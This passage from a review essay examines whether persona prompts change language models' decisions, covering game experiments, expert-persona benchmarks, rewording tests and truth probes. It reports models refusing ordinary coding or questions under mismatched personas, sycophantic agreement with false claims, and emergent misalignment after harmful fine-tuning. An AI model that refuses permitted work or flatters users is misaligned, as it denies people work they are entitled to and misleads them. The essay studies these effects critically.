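The three percentages support a weaker conclusion, that at least one of the prompts very probably changed the distribution of moves. If none of them had any effect, the model's moves under all three would match the neutral move about equally often. They matched it in about 34 of 200 calls with the defensive prompt and about 59 with the beginner prompt, a gap of roughly three standard errors. The prompt's wording may have caused the change, rather than its persona.

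The defensive prompt also produced the best chess: 98.5 percent of its moves were legal, and 70.5 percent were rated best or good. The aggressive prompt changed play as intended, scoring highest on the measure of attack, but its moves were less accurate than the neutral prompt's. The search looked only four half-moves ahead, so it may undervalue an attack that succeeds later, which would count against the aggressive prompt in particular.

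### Roles that compete with payoffs

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested whether models follow a role or the rewards of a game when the two conflict. Each game had four players: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. One model played all four in separate calls, and each player had two options, such as polluting or producing cleanly. They measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

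In 41 of the 53 scenarios, the green games, the equilibrium is for everyone to protect the environment, for example because a carbon tax makes pollution unprofitable. In the other 12, the pollution games, the equilibrium is for everyone to put short-term gain first, for example because an embargo has cut off the parts for clean production. The players either had a persona or did not, and either saw a full payoff table or had to infer the incentives from the story. Each combination ran five times. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached an equilibrium.

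| Model | Games | Persona, payoffs hidden | Persona, payoffs shown | No persona, payoffs hidden | No persona, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Pollution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Qwen 32B | Green | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 7B | Pollution | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen 7B | Green | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Pollution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | Green | 100 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
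| Llama 8B | Pollution | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B | Green | 100 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |

Removing the persona raised the larger Qwen model's rate in the pollution games from 0 to 90 percent when the payoffs were shown, but had no effect when they were hidden. Removing the persona alone did not make any model play for the payoffs.

The 90-point shift is hard to attribute to the persona alone, because only the prompt without a persona included the instruction "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided." Adding the same instruction to the persona prompt might have given a different result.

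The Qwen models also probably weren't just following payoffs in the last column. In the green games, the payoffs favor protecting the environment, yet the larger model's rate fell to 16.6 percent when it could see them and had no persona. Part of this fall comes from the measure, which counts a game only if all four players make the equilibrium choice. If each player does so 99 percent of the time, all four do so in 96 percent of games, but at 64 percent each, the figure is only 17 percent. The zeros in the pollution games are less striking for the same reason, since an activist who always campaigns prevents that equilibrium. The activist's persona includes a warning that silence risks losing momentum, which is close to an instruction to campaign.

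Manoranjan and Gaikwad describe Llama as nearly constant across conditions, which is true of its equilibrium rate but not of its choices. In the pollution games with payoffs hidden, Llama's players reached the green outcome in 27 of 60 runs with personas and 16 of 60 without. Mistral's count went from 35 to 13. Neither change appears in the table above, because the green outcome is not an equilibrium in those games.

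The paper is also inconsistent about what the Qwen models chose. The main text reports that, without personas and with visible payoffs, 88.6 percent of the larger model's equilibria and 39.6 percent of the smaller one's were the "Tragedy of the Commons". One table counts 93 such outcomes for the two models combined, but it counts every equilibrium in a pollution game as a Tragedy of the Commons. The tables that list each model's outcomes by type show no such outcomes under any condition. The rate at which the models reached any equilibrium is therefore safer evidence than the type of equilibrium reported.

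### A questionnaire between the persona and the moves

In PERIL, a conquest game similar to the board game Risk, personas appeared to make little difference until a questionnaire translated them into rules. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) describe the setup in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* Before play begins, the language model's persona determines weights from 0 to 100 for rules such as attacking when it has at least twice the enemy's units. A program, rather than the language model, then chooses each move by scoring the legal moves with those weights and drawing one at random, favoring higher scores.

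The researchers used two methods to set the weights. In the direct method, the model read its persona and chose the weights itself. In the other method, it answered a questionnaire in character, and a fixed key converted the answers into weights. For example, agreeing with "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions" raised the weights for placing units near weak opponents and lowered those for placing them near strong ones.

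Fifty personas, from a geopolitical strategist to a giggling child, played 1,225 two-player games in each tournament. Another model had rated how strategically each persona thinks. With GPT-4, the correlation between this rating and success was 0.49 and 0.40 in the two questionnaire tournaments, but only 0.08 and 0.05 in the two direct ones. The pattern was broadly similar for Mistral and Llama 4, but weaker for Llama 3. Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act according to a persona may not be enough to produce realistic and diverse decisions.

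GPT-4's direct players, however, finished in a similar order in both tournaments (a correlation of 0.52), and the questionnaire players did so less reliably (0.28). If the direct weights had made all fifty players alike, the two orders would have been unrelated, so the direct players did differ in strength, but not in the way their personas would suggest. Luck in setting the weights could explain these differences, because the researchers appear to have generated GPT-4's weights only once and used them in both tournaments.

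The questionnaire's success is also less surprising than it first seems. Han and colleagues found that models readily describe themselves as their persona requires, even when their behavior hardly changes. In PERIL, the model only has to answer in character, and the key turns its answers into moves by a rule that people checked and edited. The result is useful to someone building game characters, but it does little to show whether the model would make the same choices unaided.

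### Agreeing with a false claim

A choice can also be scored outside a game if only two outcomes matter. In *The Alignment Floor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had users confidently assert false claims and recorded whether the model corrected them or agreed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Lite each responded to 20 claims under seven conditions: no persona, one persona for each of the Big Five traits, and a skeptic.

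| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed | Nova Lite agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15% | 30% |
| Openness | 15% | 45% |
| Conscientiousness | 15% | 40% |
| Extraversion | 15% | 50% |
| Agreeableness | 15% | 35% |
| Neuroticism | 20% | 45% |
| Skeptic | 15% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues call the level that Claude maintains its "alignment floor" and argue that developers can safely give such a model a wide range of personas. They say that personas have "zero effect" on its sycophancy, but 20 claims are too few to establish that. If a persona made Claude give way on one additional claim in twenty, a test of this size would still have a 36 percent chance of missing it. The test also covered only false factual claims, so the personas may still have changed Claude's advice or its willingness to take risks.

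Each five-point difference in the table is one answer. Nova agreed with 6 claims without a persona, 10 with the extravert persona and 7 with the agreeable one, so the conclusion that extraversion is more dangerous than agreeableness is based on a difference of three answers. The researchers acknowledge that the individual comparisons are weak and rely instead on all five trait personas having raised Nova's rate. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 3.1 percent, or one half to the fifth power, which treats the five comparisons as independent. But all five use the same 20 answers without a persona. If the six conditions were equivalent, the one without a persona would have the lowest rate about one time in six.

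The skeptic prompt had the largest effect, reducing Nova's agreement from six claims to one. The reported p-value of 0.046 is one-sided, and the two-sided value is about 0.09. Still, the effect is in the expected direction for a prompt that tells the model not to accept claims at face value. The same prompt changed nothing on Claude, although there were three errors left to correct.

### Changed answers and better answers

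Developers often write "You are a world-class expert" hoping for better answers. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested this on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry. Six models answered each question 25 times under each prompt. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model. On the other set, expert personas brought no significant gain for five of the six models. The sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained 8.9 percentage points from an engineering persona.

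Personas with little knowledge often lowered accuracy. All three (a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese) lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the science questions. The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points, but that was one of dozens of comparisons, and Basil and colleagues regard it as a quirk of the model.

The expert personas could have changed individual answers without changing these averages. The researchers report that prompts could dramatically change accuracy on individual questions, in both directions. If a persona corrects 15 answers in 100 and spoils 15 others, 30 answers change but the benchmark score stays the same. The 15 new errors would still matter to a hospital if they affected its patients.

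When its persona was an expert in a field other than the question's, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. This change was large and plainly unintended. The model presumably had the same knowledge as before, but the prompt had given it a reason not to use it.

### The librarian who would not write code

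Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, found a similar reaction in a stronger model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under four prompts and ran each combination five times. One prompt had no persona. The others described Maya, a thorough engineer; Ron, a minimalist engineer; and Linnea, a research librarian. Linnea was meant as a control. Her biography was as long as the engineers' but contained nothing about code and didn't tell the model to decline anything.

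With Linnea's biography in the prompt, Opus included a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer" in 55 of 60 responses. In 12 of the 60, it wrote no code, although every task required a complete code block. Its average share of software tests passed fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 wrote no disclaimers and refused none of the tasks, and its average fell only from 0.97 to 0.95.

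The disclaimers alone would be surface rephrasing, since at least 43 responses contained one and still supplied code. The refusals are a change in decisions, and they account for most of the lost score. A response without code scores zero, so 12 refusals in 60 would lower an average of 0.92 by 0.18, about three quarters of the actual fall. The remaining 48 responses averaged 0.84, so the code may also have been somewhat worse.

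Salomon and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance, but they defined the counts of disclaimers and refusals only after reading the responses. They also tested only one librarian persona. When they allowed for variation between the twelve tasks, the two models no longer differed significantly in how personas affected correctness (p = 0.116). The contrast between 12 refusals and none is hard to dismiss, but how often other personas would produce it is unknown.

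### Does the prompt have to state a rule?

One explanation for these mixed results is that a persona changes decisions when it states or plainly implies a rule for the task, and has less effect when it only names a trait. The skeptic prompt fits this explanation because it specified how Nova should treat a claim, whereas "warm, trusting" and "enthusiastic, energetic" do not. The contrast between Okada and colleagues' foraging personas, which stated an intention, and the adjectives in Han and colleagues' card game also fits.

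The two engineers, Ron and Maya, can be compared within one experiment. Ron's biography includes the sentence "The code you write is usually shorter than your teammates." His persona shortened responses by 30 percent on Opus and 25 percent on GPT-5.5. Maya's biography doesn't mention length, and her persona lengthened Opus's responses by 16 percent and shortened GPT-5.5's by only 3 percent. The model that ignored the librarian therefore did respond to a stated habit. But Ron is also a minimalist who distrusts abstraction, and nobody tested his biography without the sentence about length.

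*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* uses backstories instead of rules, such as that of a charming man who is always focused on profit. Twenty such characters played 15 rounds each against a fixed opponent, choosing each time whether to share a reward or try to take it all. Both sides shared in about 74 percent of rounds, and two of the four models shared every time in most of their sessions. Every session had a persona, so there is no baseline for measuring the effect of character, although these results make it look weak.

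The clearest evidence against the explanation comes from a board game in which the persona prompts do include rules. In *LUDOBENCH*, Jain and Kumar (2026) had six models choose which piece to move in set positions from Ludo, a race game with dice. The instructions in the aggressive prompt were to capture opposing pieces whenever possible and put attack ahead of safety. The instruction in the cautious prompt was to prefer safe squares. In one group of 40 positions, the model could either capture a piece or move to a safe square. The table gives the percentage of legal choices that were captures.

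| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66 | 84 | 88 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 71 | 63 |
| Qwen-Plus | 42 | 15 | 40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 34 | 14 | 11 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 29 | 19 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The aggressive prompt, which ordered the model to capture, raised the capture rate in three models and lowered it in the other three. Claude 3.5 Haiku captured most often when the prompt told it to be careful. Some of the differences amount to only a few positions, but Qwen-Plus's capture rate fell from 42 to 15 percent, which is too large a drop to dismiss for that reason. In another group of positions, where the alternative to capturing was to bring a piece home, the same prompt raised Qwen-Plus's capture rate from 20 to 93 percent.

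Jain and Kumar suggest that persona instructions interact unpredictably with the models' existing strategic biases. Another possibility is that the models couldn't identify which moves were captures, and so couldn't follow an instruction to capture. The prompt gave the board as a list of numbers and left out the legal moves, so a model had to work out where each piece would land and whether an opponent stood there. In positions where a capture was the only attractive move, DeepSeek-Chat made it 15 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a program choosing at random. Asking each model to name the piece that could capture, before asking it to choose a move, would have separated the two explanations.

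So the rule has to be one the model can apply. In the foraging task, higher-numbered locations were openly riskier, and a user's claim is something the model can accept or question. A stated rule may also fail because training already fixes the choice, which could be why the skeptic prompt had no effect on Claude. Manoranjan and Gaikwad nearly tested a rule against a role directly. One of their seven persona wordings told players to maximize their payoff and use the persona only for style. They report that the seven wordings together produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, but they don't report the effect of each wording.

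The librarian is harder to explain this way, because her biography states no rule about code, yet it changed Opus's decisions more than either engineer's did. The biography had no such effect on GPT-5.5, and the researchers who wrote it expected it to have no effect, so it is hard to argue that being a librarian plainly implies not being a programmer. If any identity that turns out to have an effect can be said to "plainly imply" a rule, no result could count against the explanation. I think the most plausible version is that a stated rule makes a change more likely and easier to predict, while an identity without one may have no effect or one its writer never considered, depending on the model.

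That version can be tested. Before any model sees the prompts, a group of people could read each one and say which option it calls for. Where most of them name the same option, the model's choices should shift toward it, and where they disagree, the shift should be smaller or vary between models. The bank could compare three prompts for its 58-year-old client:

- "You are a cautious financial adviser."
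- "You are a cautious financial adviser who recommends bonds to clients within ten years of retirement."
- "Recommend bonds to clients within ten years of retirement."

If the second and third prompts change the advice equally and the first doesn't change it, the rule is causing the change and the description of the adviser adds nothing. That might satisfy the bank, which wanted the rule followed. But the bank would still have no evidence about how the model advises a 35-year-old client, to whom the rule doesn't apply and for whom "cautious" is the only guidance.

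## Whether an effect holds for new questions, wordings and stakes

The bank might test its cautious adviser persona on 200 invented clients before using it with thousands of real ones. If the bank then concludes that the persona works, that conclusion is mostly about clients it never tested. The test supports the conclusion only if the effect follows some pattern. Suppose the persona raises the chance that the model recommends bonds by 20 points for one client, lowers it by 15 for another and leaves it unchanged for a third, and nothing about the clients explains the differences. The persona has changed the model's decisions, but these results don't help predict its effect on a fourth client.

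If an adviser prefers the safer option whenever a client can't afford a loss, someone who knows this can predict what the adviser will do in a new case. A model's one-off reaction to a prompt may be just as large as the effect of a consistent preference, but it doesn't allow such predictions. To tell them apart, a tester has to change something that shouldn't alter the effect, such as the question, the wording of the prompt or the units of the stakes, and check whether the effect remains.

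### Measuring the effect of one attribute

In the forced-choice test used by Zhou and colleagues, the prompt contains four worked examples, a one-sentence persona, a situation and the options A and B. They define a persona effect as the change in log odds when one attribute of the persona changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same:

persona effect = ln( P(A)/P(B) ) with the first value − ln( P(A)/P(B) ) with the second.

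For example, A might be the bank's bond portfolio and the attribute might be tolerance for risk. The model chooses A with probability 0.60 when prompted with "You accept little risk" and 0.40 when prompted with "You accept a lot of risk". The log odds are about 0.41 and −0.41, so the persona effect is about 0.81.

Log odds make questions easier to compare, because the same push moves a probability much less near 0 or 100 percent than near 50.

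### Gains and the prediction score

The study compares each model's base checkpoint, saved after pre-training, with a version trained further as an assistant. The gain is the persona effect after this further training divided by the effect in the base checkpoint. If the trained model in the example gives A probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, its persona effect is 1.60 and the gain is about 2.

The simplest hypothesis, shared scaling, is that training multiplies every persona effect by the same gain. Under the alternative, each attribute has its own gain for each of three kinds of question (opinions, decisions and social judgments), which makes 171 gains for 57 attributes.

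To predict a trained model's response to a new question, Zhou and colleagues measure the persona effect on that question in the base checkpoint and multiply it by the gain. If the base effect is 0.30 and the gain is 2, the prediction is 0.60. They score the predictions with

Q² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual)².

If the actual effect is 0.50, the score for this case is 1 − 0.01/0.25 = 0.96. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that personas have no effect scores 0. One point is 0.01 on this scale.

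The attributes range from age and religion to exercise habits and social media use. The researchers fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones, using seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Separate gains helped most in OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, where they beat shared scaling by 3.10 points. They beat it by 1.28 points in Qwen2.5. The confidence intervals for the other five pairs included zero, and two of the estimates were almost exactly zero.

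Even in OLMo-3, separate gains reduced the typical error only slightly, from 1.054 to 1.010 log-odds units, on new questions where the typical persona effect was 1.72. But they did capture a real irregularity. The first stage of OLMo-3's further training strengthened the persona effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender in all three question types.

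Shared scaling by itself scored between 0.62 and 0.79 across the seven pairs. Every prediction starts from the base checkpoint's effect on the new question itself, so these scores don't show that a persona's effect on one question can be predicted from its effects on others. Suppose a cautious persona pushed a model toward the safe option on loans and toward the risky one on insurance, both before and after training. Shared scaling could score 1, even though nobody could have predicted the insurance result from the loan result. To predict untested clients from tested ones, the bank would have to run a different test.

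A low score also doesn't mean that personas have no effect. An effect of 1.72 would raise a probability from 50 to 85 percent. The study assumes that such effects exist and tests whether patterns in them carry over.

### After a rewording

Zhou and colleagues then reworded the prompt, for example by describing the persona in the third person and asking what "the respondent" would select. They compared two ways of predicting the trained model's effects under the new wording. One reused the gains from the old wording, with a single multiplier to correct their overall size. The other refitted all the gains on answers to the new wording. Refitting predicted better in all six pairs tested, by 0.81 to 3.91 points. In three pairs, the reused gains predicted worse than shared scaling. Changing only the worked examples hurt the predictions less, and the old gains often remained useful.

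A researcher who only compared the old and new gains could easily miss this. When both the wording and the examples changed, the two sets of gains correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Once the researchers subtracted the average gain from each set, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63.

Both figures can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose that training multiplies the effect of risk tolerance by 1.1 and the effect of age by 0.9 under the old wording, and by 0.9 and 1.1 respectively under the new wording. All four gains are close to 1, so the correlation between the two wordings is 0.98 without subtracting the mean, but it is −1 after subtracting it. If the base effects are equal, using the old gains to predict the new effects produces about four times the squared error of using a gain of 1 for both attributes.

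Another of the study's comparisons is more useful to the bank, which has only the finished model. It uses the persona effects a trained model shows under one wording to predict the effects for the same questions under another. In five of six models, these predictions scored between 0.69 and 0.81. In the sixth, Qwen3, they scored only 0.28, but multiplying all the effects by one number raised the score to 0.81, so the rewording had mainly changed their strength. Refitting scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher than using a single multiplier.

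Zhou and colleagues sensibly conclude that effects should be measured again when the wording changes, but their figures also show that most of the effect remained. A score of 0.75 means that the typical error is half the size of the typical effect. If the bank had measured an effect of 1.0 under one wording, it could reasonably expect an effect in the same direction under another, but not of the same size.

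Persona effects carry over less well to a different model. When the researchers used one model's persona effects to predict another's, with one multiplier to adjust their size, the median score was 0.47. A trait also has much less effect inside a longer description. When the researchers added a single trait to a full profile, which could run to thousands of tokens, the trait kept only 2 to 10 percent of its standalone effect in the base checkpoints and about 9 to 13 percent in the trained versions for which they give figures. The comparison doesn't separate the profile's content from its length, but either way a bank that tests "You are a cautious financial adviser" alone may greatly overestimate the line's effect inside a long system prompt.

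### A selfish persona that cooperates

In these tests, rewording mostly changed the size of the effects. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that a change of units can reverse their direction. (This is not the team behind *The Personality Illusion*.) They had copies of the same model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each player is a suspect under interrogation who picks Option A or Option B and tries to keep its total penalty low. If the other player picks A, the penalty is 6 for choosing A and 10 for choosing B. If the other picks B, the penalty is 0 for A and 2 for B. A always gives the player who chooses it a lower penalty, but two players who both pick B do better than two who both pick A, so the researchers count B as cooperation.

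They multiplied all the penalties by a constant, using ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the numbers but not the incentives, so game theory predicts no change in play. Each player also got a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

| Model | Largest penalty 1 or less | Largest penalty 2.5 or more |
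|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +57.7 | +68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite consistently behaved as the personas suggest. Grok and Qwen3 cooperated more under the selfish persona at every stake size. Over the whole experiment, Qwen3 cooperated 7 percent of the time with a prompt describing it as cooperative and 80 percent with one describing it as selfish.

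Han and colleagues suggest that the story is ambiguous. A cooperative suspect might cooperate with the other suspect or with the police, and someone who helps the police betrays the partner. If Qwen3 read the persona the second way, it followed its role closely and the label "cooperation" for Option B was wrong for that reading. Nobody tested this, but a persona such as "You are loyal to your partner" would make it easy to test. Such a label could lead a tester who saw only the negative number to conclude that the model had ignored or defied its persona, when the persona may have had a very large effect in a direction consistent with its wording.

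The ambiguity alone can't explain the reversals in Claude and Gemini 3.5, because the story is the same at every stake size. Claude's persona effect went from −23 points when the largest penalty was 1 to +21 when it was 2.5. Decimals alone don't explain this either, since the penalty table that includes 2.5 also contains 0.5 and 1.5. In a separate check on Gemini 3.5, writing the same amounts with three decimal places instead of two changed overall cooperation by about a point or less, but that check didn't measure the persona effect.

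Each persona had only one wording per language, so the reversal may be due to the sentence "You are selfish." and not to selfishness in general. Every player had a persona, so we can't tell which of the two personas changed how the model usually plays. The averages cover five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximize its reward. Four of the six models are small, cheap versions, and larger ones may be more consistent.

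Still, a consistent effect can mislead, as Claude's results show. At the eight larger stake sizes, the cooperative persona always raised cooperation, by 16 to 28 points. A tester who had tried only those eight, with penalties from 2.5 to 10,000, would have had good statistical grounds to expect the same at the next stake size. But at the two smaller stake sizes, the persona lowered cooperation by 21 and 23 points. Confidence intervals can't protect against this error, because they describe only situations like those in the sample.

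### When a word outweighs the payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers often label the two moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, swapped these labels in a single-round game, so that "Cooperate" named the move that paid more whatever the other player did. GPT-4.1, with no persona, still chose "Defect" in all 40 decisions.

The model may have been responding to the word "Defect", or it may have learned from textbooks that "Defect" is the correct answer to a prisoner's dilemma. Nakajima notes that the experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't use the same labels in a different kind of game. In either case, the payoffs in the prompt did not determine the choice. A Gemini model tested the same way mostly chose the move with the higher payoff.

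Adding a persona reversed GPT-4.1's choice. The study used sixteen personas, each a sentence with a name, age, occupation and traits such as agreeable or competitive. All sixteen shifted the model toward the better-paying move, whatever their traits. This does not show that personas make the model attend to payoffs, because the better-paying move was now labeled "Cooperate" and the personas may have made that word more attractive. The study also did not test a neutral sentence of the same length, so any text in that position might have had the same effect.

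A second result comes from a repeated game whose prompt stated the chance of another round. The original sentence began "After every round there is". A replacement with the same meaning began "At the end of each round there is" and appeared elsewhere in the prompt. GPT-4.1 without a persona cooperated in 0 of 40 opening moves with the original and in 37 of 40 with the replacement. Nakajima chose this sentence because it produced the largest change among several candidates, but confirmed the effect in new games.

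The personas were much less sensitive to the same edit. Nakajima had classed eight of them as leaning toward cooperation and eight as leaning toward defection, based only on their traits. With the original sentence, the first group cooperated 53 points more often than the second when another round was unlikely and 51 points more often when it was likely. With the replacement, the gaps were 67 and 72 points. The edit almost completely reversed the default behavior but only somewhat widened the gap between the groups. The test covered one model, with six games per persona in each condition, and the personas' names and occupations varied along with their traits. But it shows that a model's default can change easily while the contrast between two personas stays fairly stable, so a tester should measure the two separately.

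### Reading an effect that is large but fragile

A change from 0 to 37 cooperative moves in 40 is a change in decisions by any coding rule, even if another prompt would undo it. If a bank's prompt has such an effect, some clients receive different advice. The effect's fragility does put its explanation in doubt. Saying "the model became selfish" implies that other descriptions of selfishness would work too, that the opposite description would have the opposite effect, and that the units of the penalties wouldn't matter. Where these predictions fail, it is more accurate to say that this sentence, in this prompt, at these stakes, produced these choices.

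The paraphrase baseline tests whether an effect holds for new wordings, but not for new questions or stakes. At penalties of 6 and 10, several rewordings of "You are selfish." might all reduce Claude's cooperation, and the tester would reasonably attribute the effect to the meaning. But the tester would miss the reversal, which would appear only at smaller penalties. It is better to test every wording in every kind of situation and report both the average effect and how much it varies.

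The result can also depend on how a prompt supplies a role. In one case in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, GPT-5.5 chose to redirect a conflict when working in Korean, but to confront the other person when playing a Korean speaker in English. A tester who used only one of these methods might mistake its result for the advice the model generally associates with Korean speakers.

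Sensitivity to framing doesn't rule out a policy, because a policy can depend on features of a situation that economists consider irrelevant. People are sensitive to framing too. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people reverse their choices when the same problem is described in terms of losses instead of gains, yet few would conclude that people have no preferences.

But the resemblance is weaker than it sounds. Han and colleagues compared their results with experiments on people, in which raising the stakes usually changes behavior modestly, in much the same direction across studies of a given game, and mainly when the sums are large relative to income. The models' cooperation changed by as much as 64 points, in different directions for different models, and much of the change came at the smallest stakes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people played for money and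 the models for numbers without consequences. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask people to play a selfish suspect for imaginary penalties of 0.6 and 6, and see whether any became more cooperative than people playing a cooperative suspect.

Zhou and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using American survey data to test whether models playing members of different demographic groups differ in the same direction as the real groups do. The models got the direction right 57 to 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95 percent of the time. So the models often get the direction wrong even where the differences between real groups are stable.

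The reply also doesn't solve the bank's problem. Suppose the cautious adviser recommends bonds when a client's savings appear as "$500,000" and shares when they appear as "$0.5 million". A human adviser might conceivably make the same mistake, but the client would still get the wrong portfolio, and a test that used only the first format would not detect the problem.

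## Reading the model's internal activations

The tests so far use what a model writes or chooses, so they can show that a prompt changed a decision, but not what changed inside the model to produce it. Anyone who runs an open model can record its activations at every layer. Researchers interpret these with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from the activations.

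### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a statement as true. She starts with statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and the same sentence with "Germany". She then takes four steps:

1. Feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer as the model reads the last token. In a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives a list h of about 4,000 numbers.
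2. Fit a weight for each of these numbers so that the score s = w · h + b is high for true statements and low for false ones. In logistic regression, the usual method, s is the log odds that the statement is true.
3. Test the probe on statements it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects.
4. Keep the weights fixed and apply the probe to the statements of interest.

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this type, with some extra processing, that Bürger and colleagues trained on layer 12 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It distinguished true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy.

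To test a persona, the researcher scores the same statements with and without it. If the score for "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" rises when the model plays Charles Darwin, the persona may have changed what the model represents as true.

### Historical characters and their errors

Sturgeon, Africa and Black ran this test in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 personas, including Darwin, Thucydides and an unnamed Renaissance adviser. For each persona, they collected 120 statements that are false today but the persona would have believed, and 120 false statements on similar topics that it would have rejected. The second set shows whether a method raises the scores of all falsehoods.

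With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered every question about its identity in character, but a judge model rated its answers to open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, only 59 out of 100 for being in character. The researchers found little change in how the model represented truth.

The study compared prompting with three kinds of training. Persona fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers in character. Character training started from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then trained the model on its own self-descriptions in that role. The third kind assigned no character and trained the model on bad medical advice. The resulting model showed emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior after training on narrow harmful data.

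To compare trained models, the researchers put the probe scores on a common scale, where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1:

calibrated score = (s − average for false) / (average for true − average for false).

The lift is the rise in this score after training. One behavioral test put a false claim in the model's earlier reply and followed it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the model stood by the claim. In a separate test, the model answered a question whose answer depended on the claim.

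| Training | Falsehoods scored by the probe | Lift | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Errors of the persona's era | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | Errors of the persona's era | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning therefore moved the persona's errors only a twentieth of the way from false to true. Models with only a system prompt defended these errors even less often than the fine-tuned ones. The misaligned model changed more, although it gave misaligned answers to only 6 percent of open questions. A model trained on three harmful datasets gave misaligned answers 38 percent of the time, and the lift rose to 0.51.

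The rows are not fully comparable. The paper calls character training's +0.124 a lift in one passage, but in another it is the difference between the changes for believed and rejected falsehoods. The misaligned model's 56 percent covers 13 kinds of false claims, including claims about ordinary facts. The model defended every kind at high rates, so its firmness can't be due only to the historical claims it had come to represent as closer to true.

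The 14.2 percent may also understate how well the fine-tuned models imitated their personas. Darwin's prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so a model imitating him accurately might soften a claim when told that experts disagree, and the judge didn't count a softened claim as defended. But modesty can't explain the whole result, because the fine-tuned models defended 64.9 percent of true statements from the persona's era.

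### Why prompting still produced a gap of 0.86

The same study reports a "protection gap" of +0.86 under prompting, which looks larger than any lift in the table. But the gap is in raw probe scores, not on the scale from 0 to 1, and it is a difference between two changes:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods.

A gap can be positive even when both scores fall. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the average score of falsehoods the persona believes by 0.91 and that of falsehoods it rejects by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. It also lowered the scores of simple truths by 2.38. Chat formatting can shift all of a probe's scores together, so the general fall is not evidence that the model had begun to doubt everything. The gap shows that scores fell less for the falsehoods the persona believes than for those it rejects, but the model could still represent both as false.

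Sturgeon and colleagues call this a small selective shift, but its size is hard to judge. In one appendix, true statements from the persona's era have an average raw score of +0.41 and rejected falsehoods average −0.97, a difference of 1.38. If the difference is similar at layer 56, the 0.86 gap they measured there is more than half of it. For the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the gap under prompting was only 0.033, apparently on the calibrated scale, and was positive for nine of the 15 personas. So the evidence that prompting barely affects the representation of truth is clearer for Qwen 3 8B.

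Much of the gap may not depend on who the persona is. In another condition, the researchers replaced the system prompt with 32 biographical facts, the method that Berczi and colleagues used for Voldemort. In Llama, the gap was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about the other personas, and 0.33 with neutral facts. But in Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

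The Llama figures for these controls, like the breakdown by type of statement, come from layer 30. In the researchers' check, the probe at that layer did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones in chat format. The probe at layer 56 scored a random true statement above a random false one 92 percent of the time. The gap of 0.86 is therefore better supported than the control and breakdown figures that would help explain it.

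### When to retrain the probe

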